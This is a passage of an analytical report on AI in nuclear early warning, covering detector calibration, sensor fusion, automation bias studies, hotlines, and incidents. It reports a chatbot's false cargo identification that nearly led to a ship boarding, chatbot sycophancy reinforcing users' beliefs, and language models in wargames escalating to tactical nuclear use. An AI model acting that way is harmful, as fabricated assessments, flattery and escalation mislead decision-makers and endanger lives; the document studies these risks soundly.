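Most detectors attach a confidence score to each detection. The scores are calibrated if they match the detector's accuracy; for example, about 80% of detections with a score of 0.8 should be correct. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors in new settings, warns that calibration often breaks down when conditions change. The detector may then give high scores to wrong detections or low scores to correct ones. Restoring calibration is difficult without labelled examples from the new conditions, and no such examples exist for a nuclear attack.

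Training a detector to avoid confident mistakes has limited benefit. *Boosting Infrared Small Target Detection via Logit-Domain Contrast and Adaptive Shape Refinement* (2026) notes that many false alarms may remain in complex scenes even after two other improvements, and adds an extra penalty for those with high scores.

Efforts to improve calibration can also make it worse. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) examined detectors that look for people in infrared images from drones, where a person fills 0.09% of the image on average. One standard training method penalizes a detector when its confidence does not match whether the detection was correct. It counts a detection as correct only if the detector's box overlaps the true box by enough. With such a small target, a slight shift makes the overlap too small, so the method lowered the detector's confidence in boxes that were visibly on target.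 On one public dataset, calibration was worse with the method than without it in every group of images.

A score can mislead even if the detector is perfectly calibrated on its training data. If developers train a filter on equal numbers of real and false tracks, a score of 0.8 means that the evidence is four times as likely to come from a missile as from something else. In service, with 1,200 false tracks for every real one, the same score means a chance of about 0.3% that the track is real. An operator who read the score as 80% would overestimate that chance by a factor of more than 200.

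Calibration does not determine how many attacks a warning system will miss. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) makes the same point about fire detection, where better calibrated scores do not by themselves guarantee a given miss rate. If a third of real launches looked ambiguous and correctly received scores of about 0.3, a system with an alarm threshold of 0.5 would miss that entire third.

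### Deception and updates

An adversary could try to make an attack look harmless, or a third party could try to make something harmless look like an attack. Either might also try to corrupt the training data. People can be deceived too, but copies of one program share the same weakness, and if a filter hides tracks, operators can't notice that something is odd about them.

Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, interviewed 32 experts on nuclear security and technology. They list "improved warning confidence" first among the opportunities from the new technologies. They also report a concern that AI could make the information people rely on less trustworthy, in which case keeping a human in the loop would be necessary but might not be enough.

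Updates are a more routine source of trouble, because retraining a network to recognize a new missile changes numbers throughout it, which can alter how it scores missiles it already handled well. Stengel expects developers to add new weapons to the training data as other countries build them. Space Operations Command describes FORGE as built for continuous delivery of new capabilities, and SciTec planned four major deliveries in the two years after October 2025. Freezing the software is not a good solution, because new missiles would gradually make it outdated.

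But a test result applies only to the version tested. After each retraining, developers would have to show again that the system can achieve an 80% cut without discarding real events. Crews also learn how a system behaves by working with it, as Petrov had, and an update can suddenly make some of that knowledge wrong. Developers can reduce this risk by replaying the whole archive through each new version and running it beside the old one before crews depend on it.

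### What a fused verdict can hide

Sensor fusion means combining data from several sensors into one track or one decision. Software can combine the final decisions of separate satellite and radar programs, or it can combine their signals before either program has made a decision. The second method can be more accurate, because two signals too faint to set off an alarm separately may be convincing together. Fusion also reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor and lets the system keep working if one fails.

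The difficulty is that one number can stand for very different evidence. In the terms of Bayes' rule, fusing independent sensors means multiplying their likelihood ratios. Suppose a crisis has raised the chance of an attack to 1 in 100 and the combined ratio is 900. The software would report a 90% chance of attack in all three of these invented cases:

| Satellite's ratio | Radar's ratio | Radar result | Fused chance of attack | Chance if the satellite data are worthless |
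|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | Faint track | 90% | 23% |
| 900 | 1 | No data, because the radar did not cover the area | 90% | 1% |
| 90,000 | 0.01 | No track where the radar should have found one | 90% | 0.01% |

In the first case, two kinds of sensor agree. In the second, the assessment relies on the satellite alone. In the third, the sensors contradict each other, which is how officers recognized the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. A president who received only the 90% figure could not tell which case had occurred.

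The arithmetic in every row is correct if the ratios are correct. But a ratio of 90,000 means that the satellite program would produce such evidence less than once in 90,000 peaceful cases, and developers would need a very large and varied set of recordings to establish that. If the program is overconfident, its error can outweigh the evidence from a radar that is working perfectly.

More data can also make confidence scores less reliable. *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026), a study of infrared person detection, distinguishes how much a second thermal channel improves detection from how much it worsens calibration, which depends partly on the scale of the targets. A fused detector could therefore find more missiles while producing less reliable confidence scores.

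### What Chinese researchers have written

China is building its warning system when these techniques are already available, so it could adopt sensor fusion from the start. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) concludes that China "likely lacks" dual phenomenology safeguards. Richter and Tom, writing in April for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, believe China prefers technical fixes for false alarms to political or procedural ones that might slow its response.

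The evidence cited here comes mainly from Chinese military and technical writing. Researchers linked to a missile test complex in Xinjiang designed a system that fuses data from several sensors to recognize ballistic missiles faster and more automatically. Studies from 2017 and 2018 used machine learning to combine a missile's characteristics into one output. Several Chinese analysts expect AI to help distinguish real alarms from false ones and give leaders more time. An earlier analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that the writers worried mostly about missed attacks, unlike American military analysts. A Chinese defense university praised an official for removing security measures that slowed command procedures.

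Other writings show that Chinese experts take false alarms seriously. A 2021 article in the armed forces' newspaper cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as a warning against automated retaliation. Researchers at the Air Force Early Warning Academy have studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites and how to suppress them. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, argued in 2024 that raising the readiness of nuclear forces would make false alarms more likely. Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to keep an automated retaliation system.

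They acknowledge that secrecy makes it difficult to judge "with high confidence" whether China requires two kinds of sensor to agree. Interest in fusion does not prove that China lacks such a rule. They name three signs that would suggest it has one: fused results that only advise operators, separate AI assessments for each type of sensor, and more discussion of false alarms by political leaders. They find few of these signs in Chinese journals.

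This is a reasonable reading of limited evidence, but the evidence seems too weak to conclude that safeguards are likely missing. Research papers show what engineers would like to build, and launch procedures would be secret in any case. A Chinese analyst using the same method could be misled about the United States, which is also building fusion software and asking for results in seconds. The evidence more firmly supports the finding that published Chinese research focuses more on making fusion work than on keeping the sensors' assessments separate.

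Fear of American AI adds to the pressure for speed. *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes a New York Times review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science projected that AI could let the United States cut the time it needs for nuclear decisions from between 15 and 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less, though this is not a known American plan. A government that believed the projection would have a reason to shorten its own checks. If AI helped American forces find Chinese missiles, China would also have a stronger incentive to fire them early.

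### The case that machine learning makes warning safer

Machine learning should be judged against existing systems, and the false alarms of the Cold War all happened without it. Crews work long shifts in which almost every track is false. If a filter removes four in five of those false tracks, crews can pay more attention to a real one, which helps prevent both missed attacks and false alarms.

A better detector can also reduce both missed targets and false alarms at once. In Fu and colleagues' comparison, four older, hand-designed methods found 59% to 91% of the targets in the same test images and wrongly marked 26 to 625 pixels per million. The learned detectors generally found more targets with fewer false alarms, even on images unlike those in their training, though not in every case.

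*Anomaly-Aware YOLO* (2025) describes an infrared detector that tests whether each part of an image departs from the normal background. It produced very few false alarms even at low thresholds, so users could keep the same threshold for all images. This approach may suit missile warning because the archives contain a lot of background and very few missiles.

Developers can also test software on every recorded false alarm, varying the angle of the Sun, the type of missile or the failed component thousands of times. They cannot test people this way, and an officer might face a serious false alarm once in a career. Software could also check each track against announced launches. Russian crews might have learned from such a check in 1995 that the rocket off Norway was expected.

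Another argument for machine learning is that it could save time. If software shortened assessment by two minutes and officials gave those minutes to the president, the roughly seven minutes for deliberation in Blair's schedule would grow by more than a quarter. Software could save more time in a system that waits for several officers to compare data by hand.

Avoiding machine learning may be unrealistic. The United States plans to add hundreds of satellites, and crews cannot examine everything that more numerous and more sensitive sensors detect. Software will filter what crews see, and a machine-learning model may do this better than a fixed rule.

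This case is strongest at the lowest level of the system, where operators handle thousands of events a month and soon find out which were real, so developers can measure and correct errors. It is much weaker for software that judges whether North America is under attack, because no recorded alarm so far has been a real attack. A good record at filtering tracks is therefore little evidence that a program can be trusted with that judgement. The minutes saved may not give leaders more time to decide either, since a government could use them to launch sooner.

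### Designs that keep the sensors separate

Fusion and dual phenomenology can coexist if the software keeps a separate assessment for each type of sensor. One program would assess only the satellite data and another only the radar data, and the crew would see both assessments. A third program could fuse the data to give a better track, but its output would count only as advice, not as confirmation. Richter and Tom mention a version of this, which they call "dual algorithms".

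The display would also have to distinguish a radar that searched and found nothing from one that had no view of the area, because only the first is evidence against an attack. The record of data sources that DIU requires would help if the crew could see it, not only the engineers who audit the system later.

Two programs that run separately could still make the same mistake if both were trained on the same simulated attacks or ran on the same faulty computer. A subtler problem arises when a satellite detection determines where the radar looks. The radar can then accept a fainter echo at that spot, which helps it find a real missile but also makes it more likely to confirm a false alarm. Developers could limit these shared errors by using different training data and separate computers, and by recording whether the radar found the object before or after it was directed there.

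A modern system could also keep the kind of direct sensor feed that exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 by sending some unprocessed data from each sensor straight to the command centers. Similarly, a track filter could move doubtful tracks to a second list instead of deleting them, and staff could check a random sample every day.

Waiting for two separate assessments to agree takes longer than relying on one, and a faint attack that only fused data would reveal might go unconfirmed for several minutes. Missile defense crews and troops who need to take shelter could reasonably act on the fused track at once. The delay is easier to accept for nuclear retaliation, at least for a country whose submarines would survive the attack.

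## Automated advice and the people who must judge it

Decision-support software sorts information, assesses it or recommends an action, and a person then decides. It can mislead that person without overruling them, because it affects what they know, which choices they consider and how long they think.

### How advice shapes a decision

Suppose a program condenses 40 messages from sensor sites into five lines for an emergency conference call. If it leaves out a note that one radar crew restarted its computer ten minutes ago, nobody on the call can take the restart into account. If every command center uses the same program, they will all be missing that note. Human staff leave things out too, but different people tend to omit different things, and a colleague can ask them what they left out.

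The order in which a program presents options can also affect the president's decision. If the tablet Austin Long imagines replaced the president's binder of strike options, its designers would have to decide what appeared first. Ranking the options by how many American missiles would survive favors launching at once, while ranking them by the chance of starting a war by mistake favors waiting. Both rankings could be accurate, but a president with only a few minutes to decide might see only the one shown first.

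Automated advice can shorten deliberation even when the deadline stays the same. Once a recommendation is on the screen, people tend to discuss whether to accept it, which is quicker than working out an answer from the evidence. Anyone who disagrees has to explain why on a call with senior officers, while missiles may be in flight.

Software can also make a guess look like a measurement. The chance that an alarm is real depends heavily on how likely an attack seemed beforehand, and nobody can measure that. A display showing "83.5%" would hide how much of the figure came from someone's opinion about the crisis.

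Defense One (2026) described Wharton research which found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results or applying their own judgement, a pattern the researchers called "cognitive surrender". A Princeton study found that chatbots' tendency to agree with their users gives people false confidence and keeps them within their existing beliefs. An official who already expects an attack might ask a chatbot whether the data fit one, hear that they do, and treat the answer as new evidence.

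### Trusting machines too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead an officer to confirm a launch because the software reported one, even though the raw data show only glare (an error of commission), or to overlook a real missile because the software raised no alarm (an error of omission).

The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to think it more reliable than the alternative. It can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and relied on their own wrong judgement.

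*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports the largest earlier experiment on the two tendencies in national security, a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, people with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and those with the most knowledge were better calibrated. If the same pattern held among warning crews, a short introductory course on a new program could leave officers more trusting than no course at all. But the study compared people who already differed in their experience, so it cannot show what a course would do.

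### The West Point experiment

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university.

Each person had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country or to an enemy, using the shape of its wings and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a time limit of either seven or ten seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. The person answered, and in most rounds then received a suggestion from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still in testing, and chose at random whether its suggestion would be right. The person could then keep or change the answer.

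| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice in which people switched to a wrong answer | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice counted as rejecting a correct suggestion | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row adjusts for age, sex, practice score, and knowledge of and trust in AI. The uncertainty ranges are 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. It is less clear that military training caused it. The cadets were volunteers from one academy, the public sample came from nine countries, and the surveys were three years apart, with chatbots becoming common in between. The public's practice scores were also barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason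 to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores should remove some of this effect, but perhaps not all.

The aversion figures need more caution. Kahn and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they switched their answer to match it. The suggestions were right in about half of the rounds, so an aversion rate of 45% of all rounds would mean that people turned down about nine in ten correct suggestions. More likely, many of them had already given the right answer before the AI suggested it, so they had no reason to switch. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about automation bias than about aversion.

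The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5% of the time, against 4.6%). Whether the adviser was a person or a machine made little difference. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, and relying more on a tested system is sensible. In the experiment, though, the advice was no more accurate when the adviser was described this way. A warning officer could be swayed in the same way by a contractor's claim that new software has been extensively tested, however good or bad the tests were.

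The participants most like future officers followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians did, which is encouraging for missile warning. But the experiment differed from a warning center in ways that probably matter. Participants regularly saw both friendly and enemy aircraft, while a warning officer may never see a real attack. They also committed to an answer before receiving any advice, whereas a missile warning officer usually starts from what the software has already detected. And the experiment did not measure errors of omission, such as missing a real missile because a track filter hid it.

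The adviser's poor accuracy is another difference. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when software is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Warning software that had been right for years would be harder to doubt than an adviser that was wrong half the time. The cadets' 8.3% may therefore be too low an estimate for a crew using a very reliable system. But experienced officers in a team might do better than cadets alone at a screen, and Kahn and colleagues suggest testing experienced officers and teams.

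### When the other side's launch is automatic

A government's trust in machines also affects how its adversaries interpret its threats. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested this with British Members of Parliament and two representative samples of the British public. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia warns NATO countries against certain kinds of military action to help Estonia. The researchers randomly varied the warning. Some versions were ambiguous, while others explicitly threatened the use of nuclear weapons. In some of the explicit versions, a computer system would carry out the threat automatically.

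People found explicit nuclear threats more believable than ambiguous ones and were more willing to give in to them. Automating a threat added to its effect in all three samples, although Schwartz and Horowitz call that evidence "somewhat inconsistent". An old argument for this effect is that a leader who threatens nuclear war may back down at the last moment because the war would destroy their own country too, while a computer would carry out the threat unless someone had programmed it not to.

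The public thought an automated threat was more likely to lead to accidental nuclear use than one that people would carry out, but the Members of Parliament did not. If real leaders share the politicians' view, they may underestimate the danger of a false alarm in an automated system. The public also became more supportive of military spending after an automated threat than after an ambiguous one, so the tactic could harm the threatening country even if it worked.

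The study suggests that warning officers have a reason to take an adversary's claims about automation seriously. An officer who believes the other side's missiles will fire without a human decision has less reason to expect that a call to its leaders could stop them. But the experiment measured how people reacted to a written scenario when they had time to think and were not watching missiles on a screen. It does not show how officers judge an alarm, or whether any government would let a computer decide to launch.

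### A false report about a Chinese ship

A chatbot error nearly led US forces in the Middle East to board a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. CNN first reported the episode on 18 September, citing four unnamed people familiar with it.

According to the sources' account in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst in US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst also used AI to write up the answer in the usual format for intelligence reports, and the result circulated within the military.

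Two of the sources said armed personnel were preparing to board, and military aircraft were already in the air. Officials called off the operation after looking at the underlying intelligence and discovering the chatbot's mistake. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific branch of Special Operations Command responded to its questions.

One source said that the report "almost started a war", but that is one person's judgement, and war would have required several further steps. The crew might have let the Americans search the ship, or Beijing might have done no more than protest. Boarding a Chinese vessel at gunpoint on false grounds would still have been dangerous, particularly with American forces already at war in the region.

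Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked the inspectors general to investigate reported failures of US military AI. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material they released did not independently establish those failures. Their letter also cited reports that an AI targeting system had relied on outdated map data in a strike at Minab in Iran. The cause of that error is disputed, and sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. In The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's main AI program, says there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

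Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that the error in the ship incident arose under direct human supervision. The analyst chose the question, accepted the answer and sent the report. The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first, because it put the chatbot's guess into a format that officers associate with checked intelligence, and readers would have had little reason to suspect where it came from.

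Going back to the source material was the check that worked. Officials could do this because the material still existed in a readable form and a ship moves slowly enough to give them time to look again. A boarding party can also turn back at any point before it reaches the ship. A missile warning gives officials minutes instead of hours, and nobody can recall a missile after launch.

Missile warning is better protected in other ways. The report on the ship apparently came from one analyst's work with one chatbot, while a report of an attack on North America has to be checked by comparing data from satellites and radars that different crews operate. But no second sensor can check an intelligence assessment that an adversary is preparing to strike, and a mistaken assessment could make officers more willing to believe a false alarm.

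Schuler also relays CNN's finding that military and intelligence organizations use different AI systems with different safety procedures, and that no single standard exists for verifying their output. Therefore, an officer who receives a report from another command may not know whether AI helped write it or what checks it went through.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have also asked what language models would choose if they were the leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, and then chose a public signal and an action. The signal and the action did not have to match, so a model could bluff. The actions ranged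 from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare. No model chose to give way or withdraw, even when it was losing, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to comply. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive in games with a deadline.

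The effect of deadlines on a model's advice matters most for early warning, where every decision has a deadline. If a model gives cautious advice in an exercise with no time limit but aggressive advice with ten minutes left, tests without a time limit would be misleading.

Earlier work with weaker models had similar results. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues tested five language models separately, having each control eight invented countries at once. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

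Neither experiment had people play the same game as the models, so neither shows by itself that models are more warlike than people. Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison in *Human vs. Machine* (2024). They put 214 national security experts through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had language models simulate the teams. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed significantly on particular actions. Their choices depended on which model the researchers used and on whether it decided directly or first simulated a discussion among the players. Telling a model that the players were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, did not significantly change its choices.

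These results transfer only partly to an adviser in a real command center. In the games, the prompt casts a model as a leader in a crisis, with a menu of actions that lists nuclear weapons alongside blockades and protests. A model trained on novels, films and strategy books may continue the story as such stories usually go. A real advice system would have a narrower job, such as summarizing evidence or checking a plan for errors, and its developers would train and test it for that job. Its users could also ignore its advice, whereas Payne's games had no human leader who could refuse the model's choice. Newer models have replaced the ones in these studies, and a result for one version may not hold for the next.

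The games also test a different skill from the one early warning requires. The players mostly knew what their opponents had done and had to choose a response, whereas a warning officer has to decide whether anything has happened at all. A more relevant test would be to give a model the data from a false alarm and see whether it recommends waiting for radar evidence. Researchers would have to invent new cases, because a model trained on accounts of Stanislav Petrov could recognize the 1983 alarm and repeat his conclusion that it was false.

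The answers depended strongly on the setup, and that finding does carry over. Lamparth and colleagues changed the outcome by changing how they asked, and Payne changed it by adding a deadline. A president would see only the recommendation, not how an engineer had worded the instructions behind it.

### Whether leaders would gain time or lose it

Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, and Herbert Lin, a specialist in security technology, think present AI systems are already dangerous. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), they argue that such systems could amplify the blind spots in leaders' thinking, speed up escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information during a crisis.

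Slovic's earlier research describes one of these blind spots, which he calls psychic numbing. He found that people's concern does not grow in proportion to the number of lives at stake, and may even shrink as the number rises. In Bruce Blair's account of the launch process, the president hears how many Russian civilians each option would kill during a briefing of about a minute. Software could produce those figures faster and more precisely, but if Slovic is right, the added precision would not help a president grasp what they meant.

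Other scholars expect AI to help. Schwartz and Horowitz cite work arguing that good software could detect attacks earlier and more accurately, giving leaders more time to consider a response. Better summaries could also reduce the information overload that worries Slovic and Lin. A president who now hears one officer's hurried briefing might instead see in a few seconds which sensor readings agreed, which did not and when the next radar report was due.

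Both sides could be right about the software, because they differ mainly over how governments would use it. Recent military experience supports the pessimists on that point. Kahn and colleagues report that, with the Maven targeting system, 20 people in an American corps matched the performance of a cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the war with Iran, the same system reportedly delivered information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. The United States used the speed to strike thousands of targets in a short period. This increase in strikes was the clearest result, though the speed may also have given some commanders longer to think about each one.

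A nuclear decision is different because a president has no list of further targets to get through and has every reason to use any spare minutes to think. But planners could still use the time saved to launch sooner instead of giving it to the president.

Cutting a staff from 2,000 to 20, as in the Maven figures, also removes 1,980 people who might have noticed something wrong, though most of them were probably doing routine work that nobody would miss. In June 1980, officers recognized a false alarm partly because people at different command posts were looking at different screens and talking to one another. A smaller crew with a better display would have fewer such conversations.

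The claim about overload is the easiest to test. A military could run the same simulated alarms with and without the software and measure how often officers noticed a planted error, how long they took and how many could explain the evidence afterwards. Faster decisions but more missed errors with the software would support Slovic and Lin, while more errors caught in the same time would support the optimists.

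### What makes human approval a real check

A person's approval of an alarm can be weighed as evidence in the same way as a second sensor's report. Suppose the software's alarm leaves a 10% chance that an attack is real. If an officer approves 99% of real alarms and 90% of false ones, approval raises that chance only to 11%. If the officer approves 99% of real alarms and 10% of false ones, approval raises it to 52%. Both arrangements have a human in the loop, and they differ only in how often the officer rejects false alarms.

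Time is the most obvious requirement. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to classify an aircraft, which was enough because the evidence was one picture and a guide to its features. A warning officer may need to call a radar site, wait for an answer and compare it with the display. If the procedure allows 60 seconds and the call takes 90, the officer must accept or reject the software's assessment without the site's answer. Designers could set the time limit to fit the slowest check that matters.

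The officer also needs evidence that did not pass through the software, and the program's own explanation is a poor substitute for it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best protection against automation bias is design that makes people verify the output independently. The review also found that explanations that were too simple or too hard to follow could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. A program that mistook glare for a missile might list as its reasons that the object was hot, bright and over a known missile field, all of which could also be true of sunlight on a cloud.

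Officers could look at the raw data and record a view before seeing the software's assessment, much as participants did in the West Point experiment. This would be an inexpensive way to keep their judgement separate from the software's. It takes time, so it suits the officers who examine a track in its first minutes better than a president near the end of the process. It would also create a record of how often officers and software disagreed and which was right.

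Adding people helps only if they judge separately. If two officers each had the cadets' 8.3% chance of accepting a wrong verdict, and their errors were independent, both would accept it less than 1% of the time. If the second officer heard the first agree, or saw only the same summary, the figure could be close to 8%. The officials who stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship were useful because they went back to the original intelligence instead of rereading the finished report.

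**Authority to doubt** means that an officer can withhold a confirmation without permission and without fear of punishment. Petrov had to decide for himself that the computer was wrong, with no guarantee that his superiors would approve. Rules can make such a decision easier or harder. Kahn and colleagues warn that a military could order its personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justified. An officer who then passed on a false alarm would be following orders, so training against automation bias would not prevent it. Strategic Command's 2011 instruction, which treats an unreported missile as mission failure, already encourages regional crews to report.

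It would be better to let officers report uncertainty as a finding than simply to reward doubt, since an officer who rejected every alarm would be no more useful than one who accepted them all. For example, officers could pass an alarm up the chain marked "satellite only, radar not yet in view" without having to call it real or false. Senior officers would still get the warning in time and would know what evidence was missing.

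Training is the condition with the most direct experimental support, although the West Point study cannot separate the effect of the academy's teaching from the kind of person who applies there. Crews need practice at avoiding both errors. If every drill contained a software mistake, officers would learn to distrust the software and might dismiss a real attack, but if none did, they would learn to agree with it. Kahn and colleagues conclude that automation bias and aversion may need different remedies, because the cadets showed less bias than the public but no less aversion. Their measure of aversion is doubtful, but the conclusion is reasonable because teaching someone to spot bad advice does not by itself teach them to take good advice.

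Presidents are the hardest people to train because they have many other duties and may take part in very few exercises, while warning crews work with their equipment every day. The software would therefore most influence the person with the least experience of its mistakes. A president can at least learn to ask a few questions that any adviser, human or machine, should be able to answer: which sensors have detected the attack, which could have detected it but have not, and what more will be known in five minutes.

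## How hotlines work and how they have performed

A president facing an uncertain alarm could also ask the other government what is happening. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a message between President Kennedy and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev could take up to 12 hours to arrive, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone*. Getting an answer might therefore have taken most of a day. On 26 October Khrushchev sent a settlement offer of about 3,000 words, and the Americans needed about 12 hours to receive, decode, translate and interpret it. A harsher letter arrived the next morning, before they had finished a reply, but Kennedy ignored it and answered the first.

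The gamble worked, but Kennedy's advisers had been guessing at what Moscow wanted. Governments had discussed a direct link as early as 1958 without result. Miller (2020) recounts in *Nuclear Hotlines* that Washington proposed one after the crisis, in December 1962, and Moscow accepted in April. They signed the agreement, their first bilateral one on arms control, on 20 June 1963, and the link opened on 30 August.

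### The link of 1963

The Washington-Moscow hotline connected teleprinters, which print a typed message at the other end of a line, and was never a red telephone. The American terminal was in the Pentagon. According to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, the two governments rejected a telephone because leaders would have depended too heavily on rapid interpretation. A written message gives the reader time to study the wording before replying. Crypto Museum's *Washington-Moscow Hotline* adds the technical reason that speech was very hard to encrypt reliably in the 1960s without revealing secret technology.

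Under the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), Washington writes in English and Moscow in Russian. The receiving side translates, so it can check the original if a phrase looks odd. Each government also promised to deliver messages promptly to its leader.

The sending machine encrypted each message by combining its characters, one by one, with random characters on a paper tape. The receiving machine used an identical tape to recover the text. Nobody can break this method if the tape is truly random, stays secret and is used only once. Each government made the tapes for its own messages and delivered copies through its embassy in the other capital. The cipher machines came from a Norwegian company, so neither side had to show the other its own designs.

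The cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio backup through Tangier. Operators tested both routes daily. A Finnish farmer once cut the cable with a bulldozer. The first American message was the "quick brown fox" sentence, which uses every letter of the alphabet, and Moscow replied with a poetic description of the setting sun. Each American team had an officer and an enlisted soldier who translated, plus a teletype operator, according to the U.S. Army's *Hotline, now 50 years old, continues to promote dialog with Russians*.

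The hotline began using satellite circuits in 1978. Fax machines followed in the mid-1980s and could send maps and handwritten notes as well as text, typically 12 times as fast as a teleprinter. Since 2008 the hotline has used secure email over fiber-optic cable, with two satellite circuits as backup and a chat channel for the operators. The presidents can speak on a separate voice link, which now also carries video. Biden and Putin held their first video call on it in December 2021.

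### Routine notices and lines in the field

For decades most official messages about nuclear forces went through a different channel, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. One is in the US State Department and the other is in Russia's defense ministry. In 1983 a group led by Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed centers where officers would watch for nuclear incidents around the clock and discuss doctrine with their counterparts. The 1987 agreement gave the centers the narrower job of exchanging the notices that treaties require.

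*Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) describes how the American and Russian centers exchange notices. The two sides agree on the format of each notice in advance, so staff can send it without asking a senior official. Staff at the receiving end translate it immediately and pass it to the agencies that need it. They also test the line every two hours. The American center now exchanges messages with more than 50 other countries and organizations as well as Russia.

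The centers can also send messages that no treaty requires. On 11 September 2001, American forces went to a higher alert level after the terrorist attacks, and the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, used the center to tell Moscow about the alert and added, "This is not directed at Russia".

Military lines connect defense ministries or senior commanders. Deconfliction lines connect lower-level officers whose forces share a battlefield. One side might say where its aircraft will fly in the next hour so that the other does not fire on them. The United States and Russia had such a line in Syria and set up another in 2022, early in the war in Ukraine. These officers can prevent a local clash, but they do not speak for the people who control nuclear weapons.

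### Who is linked to whom

*Atlas of Crisis Communications* (Walker and Facini, 2022) maps the publicly known links between nuclear-armed states as of July 2022. The table combines this map with dates from the Arms Control Association.

| Countries | Link between leaders | Other links |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Russia | 1963 | Risk Reduction Centers; cyber, space and Ukraine lines |
| United States and China | 1998 | Defense telephone (2008) and video (2015); cyber and space lines |
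| United States and Britain | Probably several secure lines | Not public |
| United States and India | 2015 | National security advisers |
| Russia and China | 1998 | Defense ministries (2008) |
| Russia and France | 1966 | None listed |
| Russia and Britain | 1967 | None listed |
| India and China | Agreed in 2010 | Armies and foreign ministers |
| India and Pakistan | Status unclear | Military operations chiefs (1971); foreign ministries (agreed in 2004, probably disused) |
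| Israel and Russia | None listed | Syria line (2015), which had effectively stopped working |

Nine nuclear-armed states make 36 possible pairs, and the atlas lists links for only ten. Many of the gaps are harmless, because allies such as France and the United States talk constantly. North Korea's isolation is more worrying, because the atlas shows no link between it and any other nuclear-armed state. It has 33 telephone lines to South Korea, but it sometimes stops answering them for months or years.

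Two countries can also have a hotline that doesn't connect the people who control their nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan have one between the generals who direct military operations, but the Arms Control Association found no direct line between their nuclear command authorities when it last checked in 2020.

### Twenty messages in six days

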